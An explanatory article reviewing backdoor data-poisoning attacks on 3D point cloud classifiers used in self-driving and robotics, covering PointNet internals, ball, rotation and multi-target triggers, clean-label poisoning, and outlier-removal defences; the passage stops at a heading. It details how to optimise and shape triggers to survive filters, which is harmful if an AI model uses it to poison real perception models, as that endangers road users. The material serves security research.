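# Backdoor attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers and defences that partition the input

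## How point cloud classifiers work and how a backdoor gets in

A point cloud classifier is a model that names an object from a set of 3D points on its surface. Self-driving cars and robots use such models to interpret data from their laser scanners (LiDAR). A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's classifier that recognises a pedestrian correctly but reports a car when the pedestrian carries a ball. On everything else, the model is about as accurate as an untampered one. The attacker added a few examples to the training data that taught the model to classify a pedestrian with a ball as a car. The ball is the trigger, "pedestrian" is the source class and "car" is the target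 class.

### From points to a label

Each point in a cloud has three coordinates and sometimes extra values, such as colour or the strength of the reflected laser light. The points have no meaningful order, so shuffling them does not change the object. This makes clouds awkward for ordinary neural networks, which are designed for a fixed grid like the pixels of an image. Early methods either converted the cloud into a grid of small cubes, which used extra memory and lost fine detail, or rendered it as pictures from many sides.

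Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, found a way to work on the points directly. A small network h takes one point and returns K numbers, 1,024 of them in the standard design. The same h, with the same weights, handles every point. For each of the K positions PointNet keeps only the largest value that any point produced, and a second network γ turns those K maxima into a score for each class:

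f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ( max over i of h(xᵢ) )

A maximum does not depend on order, so shuffling the points does not change it. On the ModelNet40 benchmark, described below, taking the maximum gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for averaging over the points and 24.2% for a network that read them as a plain list. Adding two small alignment networks, which turn the cloud and its features towards a standard pose, raised accuracy to 89.2%.

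Suppose, for example, that h returned only three numbers for each point, and that point A gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), point B gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) and point C gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The maximum in each position is then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The first and third come from A and the second from B, so deleting C changes nothing. Adding a fourth point that gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) raises the third maximum to 0.9, which could change the predicted class.

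A and B are the "critical points" of this little cloud. Qi and colleagues prove that every cloud S has a critical set of at most K points, where K is the number of maxima, and a larger "upper-bound" shape. Any cloud that contains the critical set and stays within the upper-bound shape gets exactly the same output as S. With 1,024 maxima and 1,024 input points, every point could be critical, but the critical sets they plotted were sparse skeletons of the objects. That fits the model's tolerance for missing data, since deleting half the points at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points.

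The same property helps an attacker. By definition, a point outside the upper-bound shape raises at least one of the K maxima, however many genuine points surround it. A few added points in the right place therefore affect the input to γ at full strength, whereas averaging would dilute their effect among a thousand other points.

Two later models appear in most of the experiments. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) picks well-spread centre points, gathers the neighbours of each into overlapping balls, runs a small PointNet on every ball, and repeats the process on the results until one summary covers the whole object. Capturing this local detail raised accuracy on ModelNet40 to 90.7% using only point coordinates. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours, computes features for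 the links, and keeps the maximum over each point's links. DGCNN redraws the links at every layer to connect points whose current features are similar, then pools over the whole cloud at the end.

None of these designs is still state of the art. *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025) describes a network that beats PointNet++ by 3.9 points on ModelNet40 and by 19.1 points on a harder set of real scans. Backdoor research has nonetheless relied heavily on the three older designs.

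### What happens to a cloud before the model reads it

Raw sensor data usually goes through several preparation steps before it reaches a classifier, and each step can weaken a trigger or leave it intact.

Centring moves the cloud so that its middle lies at the origin, and scaling resizes it to fit inside a ball of radius one. The point farthest from the origin sets the scale, so inserting an object far from the original one before scaling would shrink everything else.

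Random subsampling reduces a point cloud to a fixed number of points. According to *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022), most recent methods follow PointNet in using 1,024 points per object. Xiang and colleagues start with clouds of 2,048 points and randomly sample 1,024 of them during both training and testing, so each inserted point has about a 50% chance of being kept. If the attacker inserts only five points, subsampling removes all five about 3% of the time.

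Outlier removal deletes points whose distance to their nearest neighbours is unusual for the cloud. The version that Xiang and colleagues test measures each point's distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that distance is more than 1.1 standard deviations above or below the cloud's average. It therefore removes points in overly dense clumps as well as stray points.

The last step happens only in training. Qi and colleagues rotate each object by a random angle about its vertical axis and jitter every point with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the unit scale, so that PointNet learns to ignore both changes. This makes a trigger that consists of such a rotation harder to distinguish from ordinary training data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Blackhole* that geometric preprocessing or this kind of augmentation can weaken the early triggers, both inserted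 clusters and rotations. The size of the effect depends on the pipeline, so an attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows which steps the trainer used.

### ModelNet40, KITTI and real scans

Most results in this field come from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed models of man-made objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers sample points from the surfaces of these models. The resulting clouds are complete and free of noise and background, and the objects are all aligned the same way.

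Unlike ModelNet40 clouds, real scans show only the side of an object that faces the scanner, other things can block part of it, and the points thin out with distance. In *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) tested how well models trained on ModelNet40 classify real scans, using a collection of 2,902 objects from indoor scans. They tested six models on the classes that the two collections share, and all six scored below 50%, even with the background removed. DGCNN did best, at 49.3% on neatly cut-out objects, but fell to 36.8% when the bounding boxes were shifted, turned and resized so that they cut into the objects. Training on real scans raised DGCNN's accuracy to 86.2%, or 78.1% with background left in, which was still below its accuracy on ModelNet40. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) instead tested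 models on artificially damaged ModelNet40 clouds. Average error rates reached 55.0% under occlusion and 71.6% under simulated LiDAR sampling.

*Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes KITTI, a dataset of real streets. The team recorded it in 2011 by driving a car around Karlsruhe with a spinning 64-beam laser scanner. A scan holds about 120,000 points, each with a reflectance value. They drew 3D boxes around the road users in the camera's view and labelled each box with the object's class, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist, and how much of the object was hidden or cut off.

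KITTI is mainly used for detection. A classifier receives one object, already cut out of its scene, and returns one label, whereas a detector receives the whole scene and has to find, box and label every object in it. KITTI's benchmark page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test clouds. The benchmark scores detectors by how well their boxes overlap the true ones in 3D, using precision-recall curves, which plot the share of reported objects that are real against the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector can also fail in more ways than a classifier, because it can miss an object, misplace its box, give it the wrong class or report something that is not there.

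Xiang and colleagues turned KITTI into a classification dataset. They cropped each object using its bounding box, merged cars, vans and trucks into "vehicle" and pedestrians and cyclists into "human", and discarded every object with fewer than 256 points. After they balanced the two classes, 2,662 clouds remained, and clean models classified at least 99.5% of the test clouds correctly. The test is easy, because guessing gets half the answers right and the cut-off removes the distant, thinly sampled objects that are hardest for a real system. Cropping also means that an attack can't work if its trigger falls outside the box, because the trigger never reaches the classifier.

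### The backdoor, formally

Write X for a cloud, y for its true class and f for the trained model. Xiang and colleagues imagine a trainer who gathers data from many contributors, one of whom is the attacker. The training set is then

D_train = D_clean ∪ B

where B holds the poisoned samples. In their attack these are clouds from the source class s to which the attacker has added the trigger V and given the label t, the target class. The attacker wants two things:

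f(X with V) = t, for clouds X of class s

f(X) = y, for clouds without the trigger

The trainer, unaware of the attack, fits the model to D_train in the usual way. Minimising errors on the poisoned samples in B teaches the model to assign the attacker's target class to inputs containing the trigger, while minimising errors on D_clean teaches it to classify ordinary inputs correctly. Because the model scores normally on clean test data, a trainer who checks only that score won't notice the attack.

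Other attacks vary this scheme. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) drops the source class, so its trigger is meant to make the classifier assign a cloud of any class to t. It replaces part of the training set instead of adding to it. The share replaced is called the poisoning rate, and the paper gives 5% as an example. *STONE* (2025) plants several triggers in one model, each with its own target class.

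Li and colleagues note that backdoors can enter through public datasets and pretrained models from untrustworthy sources, and that point clouds are hard to check, even by eye, because they are sparse, irregular and noisy. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) propose a less direct way to poison driving data. The attacker attaches an inconspicuous object to a few cars where data-collection vehicles will pass, so the company collecting the data records the trigger itself. They simulated this on existing datasets and left a physical trial to future work.

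### Who writes the labels

Xiang and colleagues' attack uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned samples carry false labels. A cloud showing a pedestrian with a ball is labelled "car", so anyone who compares the cloud with its label can spot the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only examples of the target class, say by adding the trigger to real cars, and keeps the correct label "car".

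Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because a model that can already recognise a car by its shape gains little during training from also learning the trigger. The attacker has to make the ordinary features less useful, or design a trigger that the model will treat as a feature of cars. Li and colleagues report success rates above 95% for their dirty-label attack and around 50% for their clean-label one.

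Parsons and Li consider dirty labels implausible in driving because crowd-sourced annotations are reviewed and outsiders cannot alter the labels when companies label their own recordings. Their argument seems right for those two cases, but it is less convincing when contributors supply examples they have already labelled and the trainer checks few of them, which is the situation Xiang and colleagues have in mind. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats control over labels as a capability that ordinary poisoning attackers have and clean-label attackers lack.

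### How this differs from fooling a finished model

In most earlier attacks on point cloud classifiers, the attacker takes a trained model and one test cloud, then adds, moves or deletes points until the model misclassifies it. NIST calls these evasion attacks. A backdoor attacker must also influence the training data, not just the later input, but needs no knowledge of the victim model and can reuse the same trigger.

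Attackers have good reason to use backdoors on point clouds, because evasion attacks transfer badly from one model to another. Xiang and colleagues trained their own PointNet as a surrogate and added 32 points to each test cloud to fool it. They then tested the same clouds on victim models trained on other data. Across nine pairs of source and target classes, PointNet++ assigned the clouds to the target class between 0% and 45% of the time, and DGCNN did so between 0% and 40.5% of the time. They suggest that two models may pick different critical points from the same cloud, so a point that decides the classification in one can be discarded when the other takes the maximum. A backdoor avoids this problem because the victim model itself learns to respond to the trigger.

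### What each side knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Papers on backdoors use these terms loosely. Xiang and colleagues give their attacker no access to the victim's architecture, training settings or clean data, but the attacker does hold 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds drawn from the same distribution as the trainer's, an assumption NIST lists under grey-box. Parsons and Li call their attack black-box, but they design the trigger on a surrogate model tuned with cars from KITTI, the dataset on which they train the victim. An attacker who had to guess what the training data looks like would probably do worse than either paper reports.

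Some defences require the training set, some a small supply of clean clouds, and some the means to retrain a model. *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a defender who has none of these and can only feed clouds to a model that may be compromised. A company that buys a trained classifier might well be in that position.

### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which the attack achieves its aim. In classification, the aim is to make the model return the target class. Xiang and colleagues count only test clouds from the source class, while Li and colleagues define the rate over all classes, so their figures measure slightly different things. In detection, the aim may be to make the model miss an object.

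Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Both the attacker and the defender want to preserve it, the defender because a defence that ruins ordinary performance is useless.

Source inference accuracy measures a defence by the share of triggered inputs that are classified correctly with it in place. It can be well below 100% minus the attack success rate. For example, suppose a backdoored model classifies 90 of 100 pedestrians with the ball trigger as cars, and with a defence it classifies 10 as cars, 60 as pedestrians and 30 as something else. The attack success rate falls from 90% to 10%, but source inference accuracy is only 60% because 40 pedestrians are still misclassified.

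## An inserted ball of points

Xiang and colleagues designed the first backdoor attack on point cloud classifiers. Later papers, including that of Lan and colleagues, call it PCBA. Its trigger is a small cluster of extra points near the object, such as 32 points on the surface of a ball. Attackers could already plant backdoors in image classifiers, using faint patterns spread across a picture or patches that cover part of it. A point cloud has no pixels, so the attacker has to add, delete or move points.

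Xiang and colleagues chose to add points rather than delete or move them. Deleting or moving points depends on which points an object already has, so it is hard to make the same change to many different objects. An attacker can, however, add the same cluster to any cloud. Added points can also represent something real, such as a ball or a car's exhaust, which produces stray points in a laser scan.

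Inserting the trigger V turns a cloud X into

X ∪ V, where V = {u₁ + c, …, uₘ + c}

Here c is the cluster's location, and the m points u₁, …, uₘ give its shape around c. In the experiments, the location mostly determined how well the victim model learned the backdoor, while the shape mattered mainly for getting past outlier removal.

### Choosing the location with a surrogate

A good location for the cluster must be easy for the victim model to associate with the target class. It must also be close to the object, because a cluster outside the object's bounding box never reaches the classifier.

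The attacker can't test locations on the victim model, because the trainer builds it only after collecting the poisoned data. In Xiang and colleagues' attack, the attacker therefore trains a surrogate model on its own small dataset. They expect roughly the same changes to move a chair toward the toilet class in any two models trained on similar data, even if the boundary between the classes differs. An evasion attack needs more than this because its altered cloud must cross the victim's existing boundary, whereas a backdoor attacker can move the boundary by poisoning the training data.

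The search for c is an optimisation problem:

minimise the average of d(c, X)

subject to: the average of p(t | X ∪ {c}) ≥ ε₀ + ε

Both averages are taken over the attacker's clouds from the source class. d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of X, and p is the surrogate's probability for the target class t after a point is added to the cloud at c. The search uses this single point in place of the whole cluster. ε₀ is the average probability of the target class before the attacker adds anything, usually close to zero, and ε is the required increase, which Xiang and colleagues set to 0.02.

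If the surrogate gives chairs an average probability of 0.001 of being toilets, the chosen location has to raise that average to at least 0.021. The surrogate would still classify nearly all of these clouds as chairs, but the extra point moves them slightly towards the toilet class. The attacked classifier then learns to associate the inserted points with toilets from the false labels in the poisoned training set.

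Xiang and colleagues varied the required push, ε, from 0.005 to 0.2 in an attack that makes the classifier label chairs as toilets. Larger values placed the cluster farther from the chair and generally raised the attack success rate. Even at 0.005, with the cluster almost touching the chair, the attack succeeded 89% of the time, so keeping the cluster close lowers the success rate only a little.

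To solve the problem, they use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves c a small step in the direction that most reduces

J(c, λ) = average of [λ · d(c, X) − log p(t | X ∪ {c})]

The distance term pulls c towards the objects, the probability term pulls it towards places where the surrogate assigns the target class a higher probability, and λ sets the balance between them. This weight starts at a tiny value, so distance has little effect at first. If the average probability has risen by at least ε after a step, the algorithm multiplies λ by 1.5 to strengthen the pull towards the objects. Otherwise it divides λ by 1.5. It runs for 3,000 steps and keeps the closest location that met the probability condition. Since a single run can settle on a poor solution, Xiang and colleagues ran the algorithm from ten random starting points for each attack and kept the best result.

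The optimised location gave the chair-to-toilet attack a success rate of 94.0%. For comparison, 50 other chair-to-toilet attacks used random locations, each at the same average distance from the chairs as the optimised one. The best of these reached 91.0%, and some did badly. A random location can therefore work nearly as well, and the main benefit of the surrogate is that the attacker doesn't have to rely on luck. This comparison covers only one pair of classes and one cluster shape.

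### Matching the density of the object

The cluster needs enough points that some remain after random subsampling. Its points also need to be spaced about as far apart as the object's own, or outlier removal may delete them.

To measure the typical spacing of a cloud, Xiang and colleagues take each point's average distance to its four nearest neighbours and then the median of these averages over the cloud:

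D(X) = median over x in X of (mean distance from x to its 4 nearest neighbours)

They then look for the ball radius r at which the spacing inside the cluster comes closest to D(X):

minimise over r the expected value of: median over u in the cluster of | D(X) − (mean distance from u to its 4 nearest neighbours) |

The attacker needs the expected value because the generator places the cluster's points at random. Spreading a fixed number of points over a larger ball increases the gaps between them, so the attacker can try a range of radii and keep the best. The attacker repeats the calculation for every cloud, and a sparsely sampled object gets a larger ball than a densely sampled one.

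The experiments used four cluster shapes:

- an even sphere, with 32 regularly spaced points on a sphere of fixed radius 0.04 and no density matching
- a random sphere, with 32 random points on a sphere of matched radius
- a filled ball, with 32 random points inside a ball whose maximum radius is matched
- a half sphere, made by keeping the points on one randomly chosen side of a random sphere, which leaves about 16 and imitates the part of a ball that faces a scanner

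Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker who uses a real ball does not need to match its point density to the object's, because a scanner samples both at the same steady rate.

### Thirty-six attacks on three architectures

They combined the four shapes with nine pairs of source and target classes, making 36 attacks. They chose seven of the pairs arbitrarily from ModelNet40, including chair to toilet, sofa to monitor and airplane to wardrobe. The other two, human to vehicle and vehicle to human, came from their two-class version of KITTI. For each attack, they trained a PointNet, a PointNet++ and a DGCNN on the poisoned data.

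The attacker used 1,000 clouds from ModelNet40 and 200 from KITTI to train the surrogate and to make the poisoned samples. The ModelNet40 training set contained 15 poisoned samples and 8,843 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.17%. The KITTI training set contained 30 poisoned samples and 1,800 clean ones, a rate of 1.6%.

Every attack succeeded at least 87% of the time on every architecture. Average success rates across the class pairs ranged from 93.2% to 96.9% on ModelNet40 and from 88.6% to 96.7% on KITTI, depending on the shape and the architecture. The surrogate was always a PointNet, yet the attacks worked about as well on PointNet++ and DGCNN, so the attacker does not need to know which of these architectures the trainer will pick.

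Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop on ModelNet40 was 1.3 percentage points, from 91.5% to 90.2% for one PointNet++ model, and no KITTI model lost more than 0.4 percentage points. Some poisoned models scored slightly higher than the clean ones, which suggests much of the difference is variation between training runs.

The KITTI attacks had an advantage because each KITTI cloud had only 256 points, so the 32-point trigger made up about a ninth of the combined cloud. The same trigger is a small addition to a ModelNet40 cloud of 2,048 points.

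For a given location, the trigger's shape made little difference to the success rate. The filled ball worked as well as the other shapes even though its points fell in different places in every cloud. An attacker therefore does not have to reproduce the trigger's exact points, which would be impossible with a real object.

Xiang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples and the number of inserted points for three of the ModelNet40 pairs (chair to toilet, vase to curtain, and laptop to chair), always using the filled ball. Eight poisoned samples, fewer than one in a thousand, were enough for a success rate above 80% in all three. The success rate also exceeded 80% in all three with every cluster size they tried, from five points to 40. With so few poisoned samples, a trainer who checks a random selection of labels would probably miss them all.

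All three victim architectures are old, but the ball also works on later ones. In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler ball trigger from *PointBA*, which has no source class, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On ModelNet40, this trigger succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against two transformer-based models.

### Trigger points as critical points

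PointNet's critical points are those that supply at least one of the maxima on which its classification depends. Xiang and colleagues took one poisoned training sample from each of the 36 attacks, fed it to the PointNet trained in that attack, and plotted the critical points. In all 36 samples, the critical points included some of the trigger's points.

They call this selection decisive for the misclassification. That is almost unavoidable in PointNet, because added points that raise no maximum leave the prediction unchanged. The small alignment networks are a partial exception, since added points can also change how they turn the cloud. The plots don't show how many of the maxima come from the trigger, and they show clouds from the models' training data.

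The result shows why removing points is a promising defence. The backdoor works only if the trigger's points contribute to the maximum taken over all points. Deleting all of the trigger's points restores the original cloud, which the model classifies as well as any other clean cloud, so a defender who could find the cluster would not need to repair the model.

### Outlier removal

Outlier removal might delete the cluster even if the defender doesn't know where it is. Xiang and colleagues tested the two-neighbour filter from the previous section. Its cut-off of 1.1 standard deviations is severe, because it would delete about 27% of the points in every cloud if the distances followed a normal distribution. They applied the filter only at test time, so the victim models had still learned from intact triggers.

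The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in per cent, across the class pairs and the three architectures.

| Cluster shape | ModelNet40, no filter | ModelNet40, filter | KITTI, no filter | KITTI, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sphere (fixed radius) | 89.5–100 | 1.0–65.0 | 89.1–99.1 | 85.2–97.3 |
| Random sphere | 87.0–100 | 81.0–100 | 87.3–99.4 | 85.2–99.7 |
| Filled ball | 90.0–100 | 84.0–100 | 89.7–99.7 | 86.7–98.8 |
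| Half sphere | 87.0–100 | 80.0–95.0 | 87.6–94.9 | 88.2–96.1 |

On ModelNet40 the filter stopped many of the attacks that used the even sphere, because it deleted the entire cluster from many test clouds. The sphere's fixed radius probably packs its points more tightly than those of a typical object. Attack success fell to 1% or 2% for sofas but stayed between 63% and 65% for airplanes. It fell much less for the three density-matched shapes, remaining at least 80% in every attack.

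On KITTI, even the fixed-radius sphere survived the filter. Xiang and colleagues do not explain this, but point spacing probably varies more within a real scan than within a cloud sampled from a computer model. That would increase the standard deviation, so the filter would keep more unusual points.

Small clusters are also vulnerable to the filter. In the three attacks examined, clusters of 15 or more points still succeeded over 80% of the time with the filter, but the success rate of five-point clusters fell by about half. Each of the five points has a 50% chance of surviving subsampling, so the chance that fewer than three remain is (1 + 5 + 10)/32, or one half. If only one or two remain, the distance from each to its neighbours is unusually large because it includes a neighbour on the object.

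The same reasoning suggests that a filter would be stronger if it compared each point with more neighbours than the cluster contains. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) reports a test of such a filter against a fixed ball of radius 0.05 holding 1% of the cloud's points, or about ten. The filter measured each point's distances to its 30 nearest neighbours, at least 20 of which had to lie outside the ball, and deleted the 100 points with the largest distances. Applied during training, it cut the attack's success rate against PointNet++ on ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, from 100% to 17.2%.

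Clean accuracy also fell, from 93.2% to 84.4%, probably because deleting the ball from the poisoned samples left ordinary objects with false labels in the training set. In this experiment, the poisoned samples were a tenth of that set. Removing points probably did less harm in itself, because a model poisoned with a different trigger, a slight deformation of the object, kept an accuracy of 92.9% under the same filter.

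Ning and colleagues conclude that outlier removal "easily" removes ball triggers, including the one by Xiang and colleagues. But their experiments use only the ball from *PointBA*, and the table above shows density-matched clusters surviving a two-neighbour filter. Neither Ning and colleagues nor *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* tested density-matched clusters against a filter with 30 neighbours. Such a filter might well work, because subsampling leaves about 16 of 32 trigger points, so at least half of each remaining trigger point's 30 nearest neighbours would belong to the object. How much the trigger points stand out would depend on the gap between the cluster and the object.

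### How physical the attack is

Xiang and colleagues present the inserted cluster as consistent with a physical attack, in which someone places or carries a real ball. Their evidence comes entirely from simulation, as they did not scan a real ball or run a field trial. A random generator produced every cluster, including those added to KITTI objects, which had already been cut out of their scenes.

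The KITTI results show that the trigger works on objects with the gaps and uneven sampling of real scans. But the simulation only adds points, whereas a real ball would also block the laser from reaching whatever is behind it. The simulated cluster also sits at the same place relative to every object after the researchers align the objects with one another, but a pedestrian carrying a ball would move it around.

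Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, add that digital triggers often fail in the real world because their designers ignore how materials reflect laser light. The classifiers that Xiang and colleagues attacked read only coordinates, so the reflection's brightness would not affect them directly, but a ball that returned too few laser pulses would still produce too few points. Researchers have tested real objects against driving detectors, which a later section covers. For classifiers, a ball is a plausible trigger, but nobody in this line of work has yet shown a real one working.

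### STONE: one ball, several targets

Each attack described so far has one target class, which the attacker fixes when poisoning the data. *STONE* lets the attacker choose among several targets at the time of the attack by moving the ball. For example, the classifier might label any object a table when the ball is in one corner of the cloud's bounding box, and a girl when the same ball is in the opposite corner.

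The attack scales every cloud so that its coordinates run from 0 to 1. The ball has a radius of 0.05 and holds 1% of the cloud's points. These replace points deleted from the object, so the total stays the same. Only the ball's position varies between targets, because if the balls differed in size, some would be easier to spot.

The positions need to be far apart, or the model will confuse one target's trigger with another's. The algorithm starts with a ball at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) and keeps adding the candidate position that is farthest from its nearest chosen position. With four targets, the second ball goes near the opposite corner of the box, and the last two go halfway up the two remaining vertical edges. A second version of the attack gives each target a pair of balls, one above the other.

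*STONE* uses no surrogate model. Xiang and colleagues found that unoptimised locations were unreliable, but they used only 15 poisoned samples. *STONE* typically uses about 25 for each target, drawn from many classes, and places the balls at the edges of the bounding box, where most objects have few points. Either difference might explain why the attack works without a surrogate.

#### How far the ball can move

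The case for using position as the key rests on the claim that a trigger works less well the farther it moves from where the model learned it. Part of the support is theoretical. The paper treats the trained network as if it classified a cloud by its similarity to the training examples, which gives the target class a probability of roughly

(A + B) / (C + B)

where A is the cloud's total similarity to clean examples of the target class, C its similarity to all clean examples, and B its similarity to the poisoned ones. Moving a small ball barely changes A and C, but B shrinks, so the probability falls towards A/C, the level for a cloud without a working trigger.

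This argument offers useful intuition but is weak as a proof. It assumes that similarity follows a bell-shaped curve, which determines how fast similarity declines. It also assumes that moving the ball by a distance d changes the network's features by at most a fixed multiple of d. That assumption gives a lower limit on the remaining similarity, but the argument needs an upper limit.

The experiment is more convincing. On a PointNet trained on ModelNet10 with the ball at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Moving the ball towards the opposite corner lowered the success rate, which fell to 5% at a reported distance of about 0.26. That distance is uncertain because the distances listed in the paper do not match its coordinates. The position paired with 0.26, (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), is actually 0.35 away. The four positions used in the main tests are at least 1.0 apart, well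 beyond either distance.

This sensitivity is a drawback for an attacker who uses a real ball, because a shift of about a third of the bounding box's width could disable the trigger. To avoid this, the attacker could presumably train the model on a range of positions.

#### Success rates with four targets

With four targets and a total poisoning rate of 1%, single balls on ModelNet40 achieved average success rates of 94.4% on PointNet, 95.6% on PointNet++ and 97.5% on DGCNN. Pairs of balls achieved 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.6%. The success rate for each target was at least 90% in every test at this poisoning rate, including those on ModelNet10 and ShapeNetPart.

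At a total poisoning rate of 0.3%, or only about seven poisoned samples per target on ModelNet40, the average attack success rate exceeded 50% in the hardest setting and reached about 90% in the easiest. When 1% of the training set was poisoned for each target, the average stayed at 99.4% or higher on PointNet as the number of targets rose from one to four. The tests used no more than four targets, so they do not show how many a single model can support.

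Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an untampered model's in the tests with 1% per target. At 1% in total it sometimes fell further, for example to 90.9% on ModelNet10, compared with 93.5% for a clean PointNet. The paper attributes this to choosing the final version of each model by the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. A real attacker could not make that choice, and a trainer would look only at accuracy. Choosing the ModelNet10 model by accuracy alone raised clean accuracy to 93.3% and lowered attack success only from 95.6% to 94.2%, so the attack hardly depends on the more favourable selection method.

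#### Deleting eight points or ten

The effect of outlier removal on the single ball changes abruptly with the number of points deleted. On ShapeNetPart, a filter compared each point with its 15 nearest neighbours and deleted the most isolated ones. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% when the filter deleted eight points but fell to between 18% and 22% when it deleted ten. Using 20 neighbours gave similar results.

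The size of the ball probably explains the jump. At one per cent of a 1,024-point cloud, the ball has about ten points, so deleting ten points can remove all of it, while deleting eight leaves at least two. Those are apparently enough to trigger the backdoor, which fits PointNet's use of maxima, because a single point in the right place can set a maximum.

A pair of balls has about 20 points, and its success rate stayed above 99% under all three filter settings. *STONE* acknowledges that deleting more points might stop the attack, and that two balls are easier to see than one. The defender also faces a trade-off, because the number of points to delete depends on the size of a trigger the defender has never seen.

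## Rotations, deformations and intensity shifts as triggers

Inserting a ball of points doesn't change the object's own points, so deleting the ball stops the attack. Other attacks alter the object itself, so a defender has no added points to delete. The attacker might turn the whole object slightly, bend its surface, or change a value other than position, such as the strength of the reflected laser light.

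Li and colleagues describe balls and rotations with one formula. If X is a matrix with one row of coordinates per point, the triggered cloud is

(I − D) X A + D B

Here A is a rotation matrix, B holds the points of an inserted object, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects which rows of X to replace. Setting A to I gives the ball trigger, and setting D to zero leaves XA, a pure rotation.

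### A ten-degree turn

In the main tests of the rotation trigger, the attacker turns an object by 10° about the vertical axis and gives it the target label. This works because clean training objects of the same class all face the same way, so the model can treat a 10° turn as a sign of the target class. A point one unit from the axis moves by about 0.17, but the distances between points stay the same, so outlier removal, which relies on those distances, can't detect the turn.

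Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and the 16-class ShapeNetPart, then trained PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointCNN. The rotation trigger succeeded 93.1% to 100% of the time, compared with 97.0% to 100% for a ball trigger. They reported that clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. A rotation of about 5° was enough for a high success rate, and increasing the angle from 20° to 40° did not raise the rate further.

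The rotation trigger fails when training includes similar rotations. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* reports a test of a 10° trigger in which the trainer turned objects by random angles. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time when the angles ranged up to 10°, 11.7% when they ranged up to 20°, and 3.4% when they covered the full circle. With the wider ranges, the training set contains many correctly labelled objects at the trigger's angle, so the angle no longer predicts the target class.

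Even the first figure may overstate how well the attack works. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also limited the random rotation to 10°, and the success rate fell from 96.7% to 7.7%. Neither paper explains the difference, but a trigger at the edge of the rotation range is probably sensitive to training details. A trainer who follows PointNet's original procedure, which randomly rotates objects about the vertical axis, would probably block this trigger without knowing about it.

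The rotation trigger is also less effective on real scans. When Ning and colleagues tested it on objects from KITTI, it succeeded 62.8% of the time on PointNet and 91.9% on PointNet++, while the ball trigger exceeded 99.9% on both. Road users face many directions, so a small rotation is probably less distinctive in KITTI than in an aligned dataset.

### PointCBA: making the shape teach less

Li and colleagues' PointCBA is a clean-label attack, so it can poison only objects of the target class. If the target is "table", adding a ball to some real tables would teach the model little.

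The training loss for each sample is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. Suppose a table with a ball added as the trigger is labelled "table". If the model already recognises the table with p = 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, so learning the trigger would barely reduce it. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned sample might be a chair with a ball, labelled "table". If p starts at 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and the model must learn the trigger to reduce it without misclassifying ordinary chairs.

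PointCBA therefore makes the poisoned tables harder to recognise. The attacker first trains a clean model and uses its internal features, φ. For each table X chosen for poisoning, the attacker looks for the rotation ω that moves its features farthest from those of the other tables:

maximise over ω the sum of d(φ(X A_ω), φ(Xᵢ)) over the other tables Xᵢ

The function d measures the distance between features. The attack limits the rotation to 25° and searches for the angle with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next angle. The attacker then adds the ball and keeps the label "table".

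At test time the attacker adds only the ball, without rotation. PointCBA's trigger is therefore an inserted cluster, and the rotation only strengthens what the model learns about it.

Li and colleagues altered half of the target class's samples, and these made up at most 5% of the training set in their main tests. Across three datasets and four models, PointCBA's success rate ranged from 46.8% to 82.5% and exceeded 50% in nine of the 12 combinations. Clean accuracy again fell by at most two percentage points.

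They also measured how much the rotation helps on PointNet++. On ModelNet10, adding the ball without a rotation gave a success rate of 23.8%. A random rotation raised this to 40.2%, and an optimised one to 53.8%. The corresponding figures on ShapeNetPart were 19.0%, 41.0% and 48.6%. On both datasets, more than half of the improvement came from rotating the objects randomly, and the rest came from optimising the angle.

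#### Why clean labels halve the success rate

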